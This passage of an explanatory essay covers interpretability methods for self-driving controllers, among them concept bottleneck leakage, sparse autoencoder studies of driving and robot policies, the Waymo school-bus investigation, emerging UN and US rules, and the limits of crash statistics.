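Training the concept predictor by itself, before the final stage, removes the incentive to pass extra information through the concept scores, but information can still leak. Suppose that when the view ahead is poor, a stopped vehicle is present in 10% of frames without a road patch and 30% of frames with one, because road crews park next to fresh repairs. The most accurate scores for "stopped vehicle" are then 0.1 and 0.3, so the final stage can get information about the patch from the predictor's uncertainty, even though the predictor has only learned to estimate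 the concept well.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the final stage would stop this leak. The patch would score 0, the car would drive over it, and the wrapped planner would no longer copy the original. That would be an improvement here, but rounding would also discard useful information. Rounded scores can still leak information through errors. If one frame in 100 has a patch and no cyclist, a network can score cyclists as 1 in all of those frames, still be right about cyclists 99% of the time, and give the final stage an exact signal for patches.

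These are toy numbers, but the effect occurs in trained models. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows that learned concept representations encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the natural remedies don't fully work. It also notes that such models can match the accuracy of black-box models. CW-Net could therefore drive within 1% of leading algorithms either because its concepts cover nearly everything the planner needs or because its scores carry much more information than their names suggest.

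The cone case is ambiguous in the same way. The display would have looked the same if the planner was responding to a feature of the track that CW-Net has no named concept for, and that feature reached the final stage through the stopped-vehicle score. Tomov's interpretation, that the planner misclassified something as a vehicle, is perhaps more natural. The two explanations call for different repairs, because more pictures of empty roads might fix a false detection but wouldn't necessarily stop the score from carrying information about other features.

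Neither MIT News nor Tomov mentions a test for leakage, although several are possible. An engineer could replace the predicted scores with the correct labels before the final stage. If the planner then copies the original less well, the scores must have contained something useful that the labels don't. The engineer could also train a small model to detect dark patches from the concept scores alone and compare it with one trained on only the labels. Another test would be to add a dark patch to a scene with no vehicles and check that the stopped-vehicle score doesn't change.

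Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that a transparent model can still base its decisions on irrelevant information, and introduce a metric for how much irrelevant concepts contribute. For driving, one could measure how much of a decision to brake behind a lorry comes from the score for "close to cyclist" when there is no cyclist. A large share would suggest that the score carries information about something other than cyclists. Using the metric requires first deciding which concepts are relevant to which decision, which is easier for classifying bird species than for driving through a busy junction.

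### What the list leaves out

A concept bottleneck can explain a decision only by using concepts its designers chose. Kim and Canny's objection to DeepDriving's vocabulary therefore applies to any fixed list of concepts. However, concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" are closer to the reasons a driver would give than distances to lane markings are.

If the list of concepts leaves out something important on the road, either the controller becomes less safe or its explanations become less faithful. The planner may be unable to respond to whatever is missing. A bottleneck with concepts for vehicles and cyclists but none for children would have to treat a child in the road as a vehicle, a cyclist or nothing. If the designers train the planner hard enough to respond correctly anyway, information about the child has to leak through the existing scores, and the display will show the wrong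 word.

Some designers of image classifiers avoid this choice by adding a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that goes to the final stage along with the concepts. This improves accuracy, but if the side channel carries enough information, the final stage may bypass the concepts, which the bottleneck was meant to prevent. Designers therefore limit the side channel during training, and an engineer can check how much the decision depends on it by setting it to zero. Another approach gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. The list for "close to cyclist" could then include the cyclist's direction and speed, which a planner needs, but it could also include information unrelated to cyclists.

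Kenny and colleagues don't present their list of concepts as complete. MIT News reports that future versions could cover more concepts, and that the researchers could explore other ways of designing and training the module. According to The Rundown, CW-Net's project page calls it a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner.

A larger vocabulary of concepts would leave out fewer things, but it would also make the display harder to read. According to the project page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production display mustn't distract them. A safety driver with two seconds to react can perhaps take in two or three scores. An engineer replaying the drive later can read hundreds, so a large vocabulary is much more useful to the engineer.

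Adding concepts also works only for causes that somebody has thought of. The team could add "dark patch of asphalt" to the list after learning that patches stop the car, but they would have to learn this another way, such as from a driver's report, an intervention on the scene, or a search for recurring patterns in the planner's activations that uses no labels.

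## Can the learned representation be taken apart after training?

An engineer who doesn't want to choose the concepts in advance can search a trained controller's activations for meaningful directions without changing the controller.

### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small model that predicts a property, such as whether a cone is in view, from a weighted sum of the activations. The engineer trains it on labelled frames while the controller's weights stay fixed. If the probe is accurate on new frames, its weights give a direction in the activations that correlates with the presence of cones. Researchers keep probes simple because a large network could compute the property itself from whatever image information remains in the activations.

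In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) trained probes on three networks that forecast how road users will move. The probes could classify a road user's type, speed, acceleration and direction, which isn't surprising, since the networks receive past positions, speed and acceleration as input. Taş and Wagner also condensed the differences between the activations of fast and slow road users into one vector. Adding this vector to the activations in new scenes changed the forecasts, so it affects the output, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues similarly used probes to read and steer robot policies (networks that control robots).

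Every probe needs labels, so researchers can test only for features they have already thought of, such as dark patches. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which compares robot policies, adds that probes don't provide a reusable set of features for comparing networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network with two parts, trained on activations that the engineer has recorded from the controller. The encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a code $z$ with one number per SAE unit, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that code:

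$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x,\ k)\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each SAE unit has its own direction in the decoder, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of at most $k$ directions, each multiplied by its unit's number in the code. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, a term that *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) traces to older work on sparse coding. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Because only a few units can be active at a time, the SAE reconstructs activations best if each unit's direction captures a recurring pattern in them.

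Some units are never among the top $k$. Their output is always zero, so they get no gradient from the reconstruction loss and stay unused. A common remedy is to add a loss that trains the unused units to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

After training, the SAE units are identified only by number. To label one, an engineer runs the controller on thousands of scenes, picks out those in which the unit is most active and looks for what they have in common. The training loss doesn't guarantee that they will have anything in common. *RAVEL* (2024), which tests interpretability methods on language models, notes that SAEs don't produce features with obvious meanings.

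### Three objects and four SAE units

In the earlier example of superposition, a layer of two units stored a cone as (1, 0), a cyclist as (−0.5, 0.87) and a fallen branch as (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an engineer trains an SAE with three units and $k = 1$ on this layer, and most frames contain only one of these objects. The loss is then lowest when each SAE unit learns the direction of a different object.

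When a cyclist appears, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder multiplies them by each direction and gets −0.5 for the cone, 1 for the cyclist and −0.5 for the branch. TopK keeps only the 1, so the code is (0, 1, 0). The decoder multiplies the cyclist's direction by 1 and rebuilds the activations exactly. The engineer can read "cyclist" from the code, even though no single unit in the layer represented it.

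When a cone and a cyclist appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The SAE can keep only one of these values. If it keeps the cyclist's, the decoder outputs (−0.25, 0.43), which has a squared error of 0.75, and the code no longer represents the cone.

A larger dictionary removes this error. Suppose the engineer adds a fourth SAE unit, and training gives it the direction (0.5, 0.87). For the frame with both objects, the new unit has the largest value, 1, and rebuilds the activations exactly. But the new unit represents "cone with cyclist", and the cone's own unit is at zero in that frame. An engineer who used the cone unit to find every frame with a cone would miss this one. The controller is the same with either dictionary, so the difference comes only from the dictionary's size.

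### Choosing a dictionary for GTRS

Two teams applied SAEs to end-to-end driving models in 2026. In July, Motzkus and Bernhard published a study of two planners, GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. They attached the SAE to the representation just before the scoring stage. The planners compute this representation separately for each path, so an SAE unit can respond to the scene, the path or the combination of the two.

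They trained twelve SAEs on GTRS and ran the planner with each SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations. These are the results for the standard design. The driving score combines measures such as collisions, staying on the road and progress, and higher is better:

| SAE units | Active at once ($k$) | Variance explained | Match with ego state | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
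| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |
| No SAE | | | | 0.524 |

Variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, predicts the driving score poorly. The SAE with 128 units reproduced 98.1% of the variation, yet the planner's score fell by a fifth. With the largest dictionary and $k = 128$, the planner drove better than it did without an SAE, although the only change was replacing its activations with a slightly inaccurate copy.

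Motzkus and Bernhard chose the SAE with 256 units, mainly for its match with the ego state, which measures how closely the best-matching single unit follows the car's speed, acceleration or route command. Larger dictionaries spread this information over more units, and the researchers worried that such dictionaries would also memorise particular scenes. Checking the match with the ego state is sensible because these quantities certainly go into the planner and should be findable, but it can't show whether the SAE represents pedestrians or cones well.

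The dictionary they chose is also small for the purpose, since it is no larger than the representation of about 256 numbers they recommend applying SAEs to. If a layer stores 1,000 features as overlapping directions, an SAE with 256 units can't have a separate unit for each. But the controllers may store fewer features, or the recorded drives may contain too little variety for a larger dictionary to be useful.

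### "Car ahead" and the traffic-light score

To name the units, Motzkus and Bernhard grouped those that were active in similar scenes. One group responded to a car in front, but its units differed in how they reacted to the car's distance, type and colour. In one scene, two of the most influential units responded to the same car at two moments, because GTRS receives images from both moments. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes the general problem. If a network represents something in several dimensions, an SAE can cover it with several units, but its design gives it no way to group them as one feature.

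The same scene had a unit for yellow markings at left turns. It was highly active but lowered the score of the chosen path, which went straight. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore report a unit's activity separately from its contribution to the score. They also traced units back to the pixels that activated them. They warn that the resulting heatmaps can mislead, because the design of GTRS tends to produce bright spots in the middle of the image whatever the unit represents.

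GTRS predicts a separate score for each aspect of driving, such as progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights. This made it possible to work out which units affect which score, in three steps:

1. For every unit and score, estimate the effect as the gradient multiplied by the unit's distance from its average value. If a score rises by 0.02 for each step of 1 in a unit's activity, and the unit is 3 above average, the estimate is 0.06.
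2. For the units with the largest estimates, set the unit to its average value, recompute the score and record the actual change.
3. Discard every connection that is weak compared with the strongest one for the same score.

The result is a circuit, a map of which SAE units affect which outputs. The "car ahead" units affected every score, and one of them, unit 58, influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the planner learned a correlation, because a car close in front often means there is a junction or a queue at a light. This would be causal confusion, like braking because a dashboard light is on.

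The finding gives engineers a good lead, and a concept bottleneck with separate entries for cars and lights might not have revealed it. But the intervention changed unit 58 rather than the car in the image. The unit got its name from the scenes that activate it most, and if cars ahead and traffic lights appear together in those scenes, it may respond to both. Erasing the car from the image but not the light would distinguish these explanations. The practical effect is also unclear, since GTRS with the SAE already scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights.

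In a simpler experiment on iPad, Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's image, and the activity of the SAE units didn't change. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's prediction back to that camera, so the SAE probably didn't miss an effect. Any explanation of an iPad lane change that cites something visible only in the rear camera is therefore false. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on the same dataset, NAVSIM, may ignore the rear camera too. An engineer wouldn't have needed an SAE to discover that iPad ignores this camera, and could instead have compared the planned paths with and without its image.

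### Switching off three units

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by removing units. The circuit showed that unit 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and units 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene:

| Measure | With SAE | Three units off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
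| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Three of the 256 units clearly had a large effect, and without any retraining the planner also did better than the original GTRS without an SAE (0.524). But the car made about a sixth less progress, because the planner now tended to choose slower paths that stayed in the lane.

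Motzkus and Bernhard report how switching off the three units changes the scores but not what the units represent, so an engineer learns how to make GTRS drive more cautiously without learning why it drove recklessly. They also report no comparison with switching off three random units, which matters because the largest SAE raised the score to 0.552 with every unit left on, so some of the gain could come simply from disturbing the activations. Another useful comparison would be GTRS without an SAE but with less weight on progress when it chooses a path, because if that also reached 0.593, the three units would be nothing special.

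### Four clusters in a single-camera planner

In October, Gagvani and colleagues published their study of the single-camera planner described earlier. They trained an SAE with 384 units, 24 of them active at once, on the planner's final list of 384 numbers. Across more than 106,000 test frames, 44 units were never active, and many others were active in fewer than one frame in 200.

They set aside units that were active very rarely or more than half of the time, and connected any two of the rest that tended to be active in the same frames. This produced four clusters:

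| Cluster | SAE units | Typical scene |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | 64 | Driving straight, slow or stopped |
| C1 | 36 | Turning left, slow |
| C2 | 34 | Driving straight, fast |
| C3 | 27 | Turning right, slow |

To test the clusters, Gagvani and colleagues assigned each frame to the most active cluster and gave each cluster the route intent (left, straight or right) most common in its frames. The cluster's intent was correct for 98.3% of frames. The clusters depend somewhat on how strong a correlation has to be to count as a connection. A looser threshold merged almost all the units into one cluster, and a stricter one added two tiny clusters. A different clustering method gave 94.3% of the units the same label.

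However, the planner receives route intent as a number in its input, so the 98.3% shows that this number is still recognisable at the end. Speed, which separates the two straight clusters, is also part of the input. The accuracies for the three intents (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right) imply that 78% to 89% of frames show straight driving, so always answering "straight" would be right that often. The clusters are a useful check that the SAE works, but none of them corresponds to anything the planner could know only from the camera.

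The measurement described earlier, in which Gagvani and colleagues varied the image, route intent and ego history, shows how much the image contributes. In the two histories, the car was either stationary or moving steadily at about 21 km/h:

| Source of variation in the SAE code | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Ego history | 24.0% |
| Intent and history combined | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
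| Image and intent combined | 7.2% |
| Image and history combined | 6.9% |
| All three combined | 4.4% |

The four rows that involve the image add up to about a third. The combined terms show that the same image affects the code differently depending on where the car is meant to go, which is desirable.

### Changing the image, then changing the unit

Gagvani and colleagues looked for units that respond to particular objects by editing the images while keeping the car's history and route intent unchanged. They used an object detector to list what was in each scene, a vision-language model to propose one edit from a fixed list, and an image editor to make it. Of 1,000 scenes, 615 were suitable. The edits included 193 green lights turned red, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs.

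In one scene, turning the traffic lights red strongly changed a small set of units, and the planned path went from driving on to stopping. Other edits failed. An image editor meant to add a stop sign also deleted parked cars, so any change in the units could have come from the new sign or the missing cars. A pedestrian added on a distant pavement had no bearing on the car's driving, and in another scene a clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the path.

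These edits show which units respond to a red light and whether the path changes, but not whether those units cause the change. To test this, Gagvani and colleagues raised one unit at a time, decoded the new code and had the planner generate and score its paths again, a method called steering. Some single units steered the planner reliably. Raising unit 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, and raising unit 326 moved the end of the path sideways in nearly all of them.

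Gagvani and colleagues then compared each unit's response to the edit with its effect on braking. If the SAE had isolated something like "red light ahead", raising the units that respond when a light turns red should also make the car brake. The correlation was weak, at 0.172, so one measure explains about 3% of the variation in the other. Their signs agreed in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers describe the two as aligned but concede that some visually responsive units don't have a clear corresponding effect on braking.

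Knowing what activates a unit is therefore a poor guide to what the unit does. Unit 137 has the strongest braking effect of any unit, but it belongs to C2, the cluster for fast, straight driving, whose typical scenes have slightly less braking than average. An engineer who named it after its cluster would have expected the opposite effect. Correlations in ordinary driving aren't reliable either. When Gagvani and colleagues raised units that were more active on sharper curves, those units more often straightened the path than bent it, although curvature is a sensitive measure.

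The weakness may come partly from the test, because a red light changed several units at once, and raising only one creates a combination that the planner has never received as input. Raising the whole set together would be a fairer test of whether the red light affects the planner through those units.

### Does the SAE add anything to the raw activations?

Gagvani and colleagues also tried to use the SAE in practice. The planner often generates a good path but picks a worse one, so they trained a small network, called an adapter, to correct its scores for the 50 candidate paths. They did not change the planner itself.

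| Input to the adapter | Reduction in path error |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 2.74% |
| An untrained encoder of the same size, trained with the adapter | 2.86% |
| SAE code | 3.44% |

An improvement of 3.44% on an average path error of 1.40 metres is about 5 centimetres. The average rank of the planner's choice improved from 16.7 to 15.6. Raw activations alone gave 80% of the improvement, so most of it comes from having an adapter.

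The remaining fifth is still of some interest if it would survive retraining with other random seeds. The encoder computes the SAE code only from the raw activations, so the code can't contain information that they lack, although Gagvani and colleagues suggest that it does. The more careful version of their claim is that the SAE makes the information easier for a small network to use. A lower path error doesn't show whether a person can also use it more easily.

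### When a 99.9% copy stops a robot

Both driving studies intervene by running the planner on the SAE's reconstruction, so the test leaves out whatever the SAE fails to copy. Research on robot arms shows how serious this can be. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests on two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. One of them, OpenVLA, completed 68% of its tasks on its own but none with an SAE in one of its middle layers, even though that SAE explained 99.9% of the variance.

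Jin and colleagues think the cause is how OpenVLA outputs movements. It chooses each movement from 256 steps, so a tiny error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors build up as the robot moves. Failed runs typically ended with the arm almost motionless. The camera then kept showing the same picture, so nothing prompted the arm to move again. The other model, π0.5, outputs continuous movements and did about as well with the SAE as without it.

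They avoid the problem with a small change to the method. They compute how much the reconstruction changes when they edit the code, and add only that change to the original activations:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,z' - W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

In the earlier frame with a cone and a cyclist, the three-unit SAE had kept only the cyclist, at 0.5. Setting that value to zero and decoding gives (0, 0), so the planner would receive neither the cone nor the cyclist. The formula instead gives (0.5, 0.87) + (0, 0) − (−0.25, 0.43) = (0.75, 0.43). The cyclist reading from this result is 0 and the cone reading is 0.75, so the edit removes the cyclist and keeps the cone.

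Jin and colleagues also tested randomly chosen units, which the GTRS study did not. In OpenVLA's last layer, switching off a unit they had selected reduced the success rate by 19 percentage points on average, while switching off random units made practically no difference. In one part of π0.5, however, even random units reduced the success rate by up to 23 points. When they looked for units that made the robot lift a bowl higher, one of the two most effective came from the random sample. A clear steering effect is therefore weak evidence that the method for choosing the unit was right.

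### Interpretable units that only memorise

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, studied the same two robot models and give the best evidence that the name given to a single SAE unit can predict its effect. They tested units in closed-loop simulation, where the robot had to cope with the consequences, and the effects matched the names. One unit was active whenever the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. When they raised its activation, the robot moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Raising a unit for carrying objects made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

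Such units were rare. Swann and colleagues inspected when each of 120 randomly chosen units was active and judged 95 of them interpretable. But many of these were interpretable only in that they responded to one particular recording or scene. An automatic classifier put between 89% and 99.6% of all units in this memorised group, depending on the model and its training data. The exact shares are uncertain because the classifier had learned from only 30 hand-labelled units per dataset. More varied training data gave a higher share of general units.

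Driving data carry the same risk. NAVSIM contains several scenes from each recorded drive, and sometimes the same place on different days. A unit whose top scenes all show one junction would be easy to name but would not help explain a stop at any other junction. An engineer can catch this by checking whether the top scenes come from different drives.

### Would another SAE find the same units?

The toy example, in which a fourth SAE unit hid the cone, raises the question of whether the units reflect the controller's representation or the SAE's design. The GTRS results suggest both. Every reasonably accurate SAE had units that followed the ego state, so that information is surely in the planner. But the score for how well a single unit captured it ranged from 0.56 to 0.85, depending on the dictionary's size and design. The division of "car ahead" by distance, type and colour may well depend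 on such choices too. The obvious check would be to compare the units of two SAEs trained from different random starting points, but neither driving study does this.

Most units also remain unnamed. Motzkus and Bernhard say that a full dictionary with a clear meaning for every unit is generally not feasible. Gagvani and colleagues name clusters, not single units, and 223 of their 384 units belong to no cluster. One of these is unit 326, the best at moving the path sideways. If such a unit made the car on the quiet street stop, an engineer could show that the unit caused the stop but might not be able to say what the unit represents.

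Both driving studies tested their interventions only in open loop, which Gagvani and colleagues list as a limitation. Motzkus and Bernhard refer to improved closed-loop behaviour, but they classify NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark. OpenVLA's failure shows why this matters, because a reconstruction error that looks harmless on a recording could grow in a moving car.

An SAE could still suggest a cause for the car's stop that nobody had thought to include in a fixed list of concepts. Suppose one unit is highly active at the stop, and the scenes from other drives that activate it most all show freshly repaired road. If the unit's response to the repaired road caused the stop, repainting the asphalt in the image should lower the unit's activation and release the brakes. Removing the unit with Jin and colleagues' method, while leaving the image unchanged, should also release them, but removing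 random units of similar strength shouldn't. Neither driving study has yet traced a single stop through all of these steps.

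## Who needs these explanations, and could a good safety record replace them?

An engineer can spend weeks using a sparse autoencoder to trace the cause of a single stop, and can rerun the controller as often as necessary. Most other people who ask why a car stopped have less time, less access or both, and some don't need to know the cause.

### Four people asking about the same stop

The engineer needs to know a cause specific enough to change and the other scenes in which it operates. A plausible but false explanation leads to the wrong repair. Testing can expose the mistake, because the explanation implies how the car will behave after the repair, but only if the tests include scenes where that prediction fails.

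A safety driver has only seconds to act, and at 35 mph a car covers about 31 metres while the driver spends two seconds reading a display. The driver needs a forecast, such as whether the car will brake for the cyclist ahead, and the reason matters only if it improves the forecast. False reassurance is the main danger, as with the cyclist whom Motional's planner never received as input, because a missed takeover can kill someone, while a needless one causes an awkward stop. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes two fatal crashes in cars with driver-assistance systems. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, blamed drivers who relied too heavily on the automation. A display that gave a sensible reason for every manoeuvre could encourage the same reliance.

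Crash investigators and courts have much more time. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a final NTSB report to take 12 to 24 months. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act or defect, which is a question about an intervention. For a neural controller, usually only the manufacturer has the software version and recorded inputs needed to answer it. A false explanation could shift the blame to the wrong party, and the manufacturer has an interest in which explanation the court accepts. *Explanations for Lawyers* proposes research on which types of explanation lawyers need in such cases.

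Access gets harder when one company supplies the driving system and another builds the car. In an October 2026 paper, the UK considered approving driving systems separately from vehicles. The paper lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the possible problems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules.

The passenger mostly wants to know what the car is about to do and whether to do anything about it. A false reason rarely causes harm during the ride, because the passenger isn't driving. Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain*, an amended prize essay, still requires every explanation to be faithful, whoever receives it. One reason to apply this even to a message meant to reassure is that a passenger who hears "stopping for the cone" may repeat it to the police or an insurer after a crash. A car that can't give a faithful reason could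 announce only that it is stopping.

### A school bus in Austin

A recent investigation in Texas shows how much officials can learn without looking inside a network. It began with a media report of a Waymo taxi passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. In response, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, opened the file *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports at least 19 violations in Texas between the start of the school year and Waymo's recall in December. The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles.

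NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes another such incident on 12 January 2026. On a clear, dry morning, a school bus had stopped to pick up children on a street with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who can advise the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

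| What the NTSB established | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The bus had its lights on and stop arms out | Video | Whether the car's software detected either |
| The car was the first vehicle to stop | Video | What made it stop |
| The car asked about a school bus with active signals | Remote-assistance exchange | How sure the software was, and what made it ask |
| The assistant answered "No" | Remote-assistance exchange | What the assistant could see |
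| The car passed while the arms were still out | Video | Whether it would have waited after a "Yes" |

The exchange served the same purpose as the named variables in Boss's log. Someone who saw only the bus's video would probably conclude that the network hadn't recognised a school bus. The exchange shows that the software had at least raised the right possibility and that a person then gave the wrong answer. Investigators could read the exchange directly because the question was in English and the answer was one word.

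We can only infer why the car stopped and why it moved off. The NTSB writes that the car was the first "to stop for the school bus", but video can only show that it stopped near one. The later question makes the bus a very likely reason. The "No" probably made the car move off, but another vehicle passed the bus between the question and the answer, so the car might have reacted to the traffic instead. Waymo could test this by replaying the recorded drive with the answer changed to "Yes", and again with no answer. The preliminary report contains no such test and no perception logs, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

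The choice of repair depends on these open questions. If the wrong answer caused the January incident, better detection of school buses would have helped only if it had kept the car from requesting help or led it to reject the answer. Waymo could instead retrain its assistants, show them better pictures, or program the car to wait whenever it detects a stop arm. The earlier violations may have had another cause, though they would look much the same on a bus's camera. Koopman writes that the recall failed to fully address the problem. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported one more violation, on 25 March.

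The case also adds remote assistants to the list of users, because one of them had the most influence on the car that morning despite being neither a passenger nor a developer. A remote assistant needs to know within seconds why the car has requested help. A yes-or-no question doesn't show whether the software had detected flashing lights with 90% confidence or had detected only a yellow vehicle.

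Regulators often describe a fault by behaviour alone. According to Covington, NHTSA began to investigate the company Avride in May 2026, after crashes in Texas that involved changing lanes, responding to other vehicles and "responding to stationary objects partially obstructing the lane ahead". The last category would cover three faults that an engineer would repair differently: the planner could miss an object, detect it but misjudge its width, or detect it correctly but give it too little weight.

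### What the rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can turn into national rules. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the contents of the draft Global Technical Regulation, including "Requirements for the submission of a valid Safety Case".

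A safety case is a set of claims about a system's safety, with arguments and evidence for each. It must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The forum's session reports, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), record a Japanese co-chair explaining that both drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. The manufacturer must therefore explain why it believes the system is safe, which is different from explaining why a car stopped on a particular occasion.

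The rules also require a data recorder. According to recommendations that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, it should store time-stamped events, such as when someone switches the system on or off, and the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a triggering event such as a collision. In April 2026, the responsible working group agreed to make camera images mandatory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) gives the proposed interval as seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after.

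These items include no activations or reasons. The images could still be very useful, because an engineer with the right software version could run the controller on them and test interventions. But fourteen seconds may not be enough for a controller with a memory, such as Kim and Canny's. The car in Austin hit nothing, so a recorder triggered only by a collision might have stored no images.

The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs calls this a technology-neutral comparator and lets manufacturers choose how to apply it, so a hand-written planner and an end-to-end model must meet the same standard. In an October 2026 paper, Japan proposed reconsidering this, citing limited visibility into how end-to-end systems decide, problems reproducing their behaviour and difficulty finding root causes after accidents. The paper suggests that the UN group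 first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements specific to such systems, and only then amend the rules. The Netherlands later that month proposed a different approach, which would regulate AI through the manufacturer's internal processes and avoid AI tests for each product.

Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The EU has had its own approval rules since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets "uniform procedures and technical specifications" for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents.

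US federal policy requires less. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and a standing order requires companies to report certain crashes. Covington reports that on 26 June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme. On the same day, it proposed dropping the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would have to stop within the same distance as others, but NHTSA calls it "an independent question" whether the software brakes at the right moment. In July, NHTSA began collecting comments, open until the end of July 2027, on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and data recording.

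According to a University of York page on driving explanations, European data-protection law includes a "right to explanation", but such rules are too general to specify what anyone in autonomous driving has to provide.

### The case for counting crashes instead

Regulators who mainly want to know whether a car is safe could look at its crash rate instead of asking for explanations. Waymo publishes comparisons of its crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Where crashes are common enough, such comparisons can give stronger evidence about safety than any attention map or generated sentence. Suppose human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles on certain streets, and a driverless fleet has 10 in 10 million miles. If the fleet were as dangerous as the human drivers, it would have had 30 on average, and the chance of 10 or fewer would be about 1 in 45,000.

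Statistics can also cover events short of a crash. A European Commission paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises tested warning measures on recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was compared with a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead indicated higher risk for the crash in about 88% of pairs (a score of 0.883). Near misses are more common than crashes, so they could show sooner that a fleet's driving is getting worse.

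Reading an explanation on a display takes a driver's eyes off the road. Explanations can also mislead, since most of the regions that Kim and Canny's filter tested were irrelevant to the steering. People drive without giving faithful accounts of their own decisions, and licensing examiners don't ask for them.

Even the school-bus case looks different when Waymo's cars are compared with human drivers. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and only one was Waymo's. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that none of the roughly two dozen violations involved a collision. He was confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are.

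That may be true, but the absence of collisions is weak evidence for it. If a collision has probability $q$ at each stopped bus, the chance of none in $n$ encounters is about $e^{-qn}$. This falls below 5% once $qn$ exceeds 3, so a clean record rules out only rates above $3/n$. Suppose Waymo's cars had met 10,000 stopped school buses. A record with no collisions would be compatible with hitting a child at up to 3 in every 10,000, which would be a terrible rate. We also can't judge two dozen violations without knowing the number of encounters. Consumer Reports (2026) makes the same point about crashes in its comments to NHTSA, and asks that companies report miles driven along with crash counts.

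### What a crash rate can't locate

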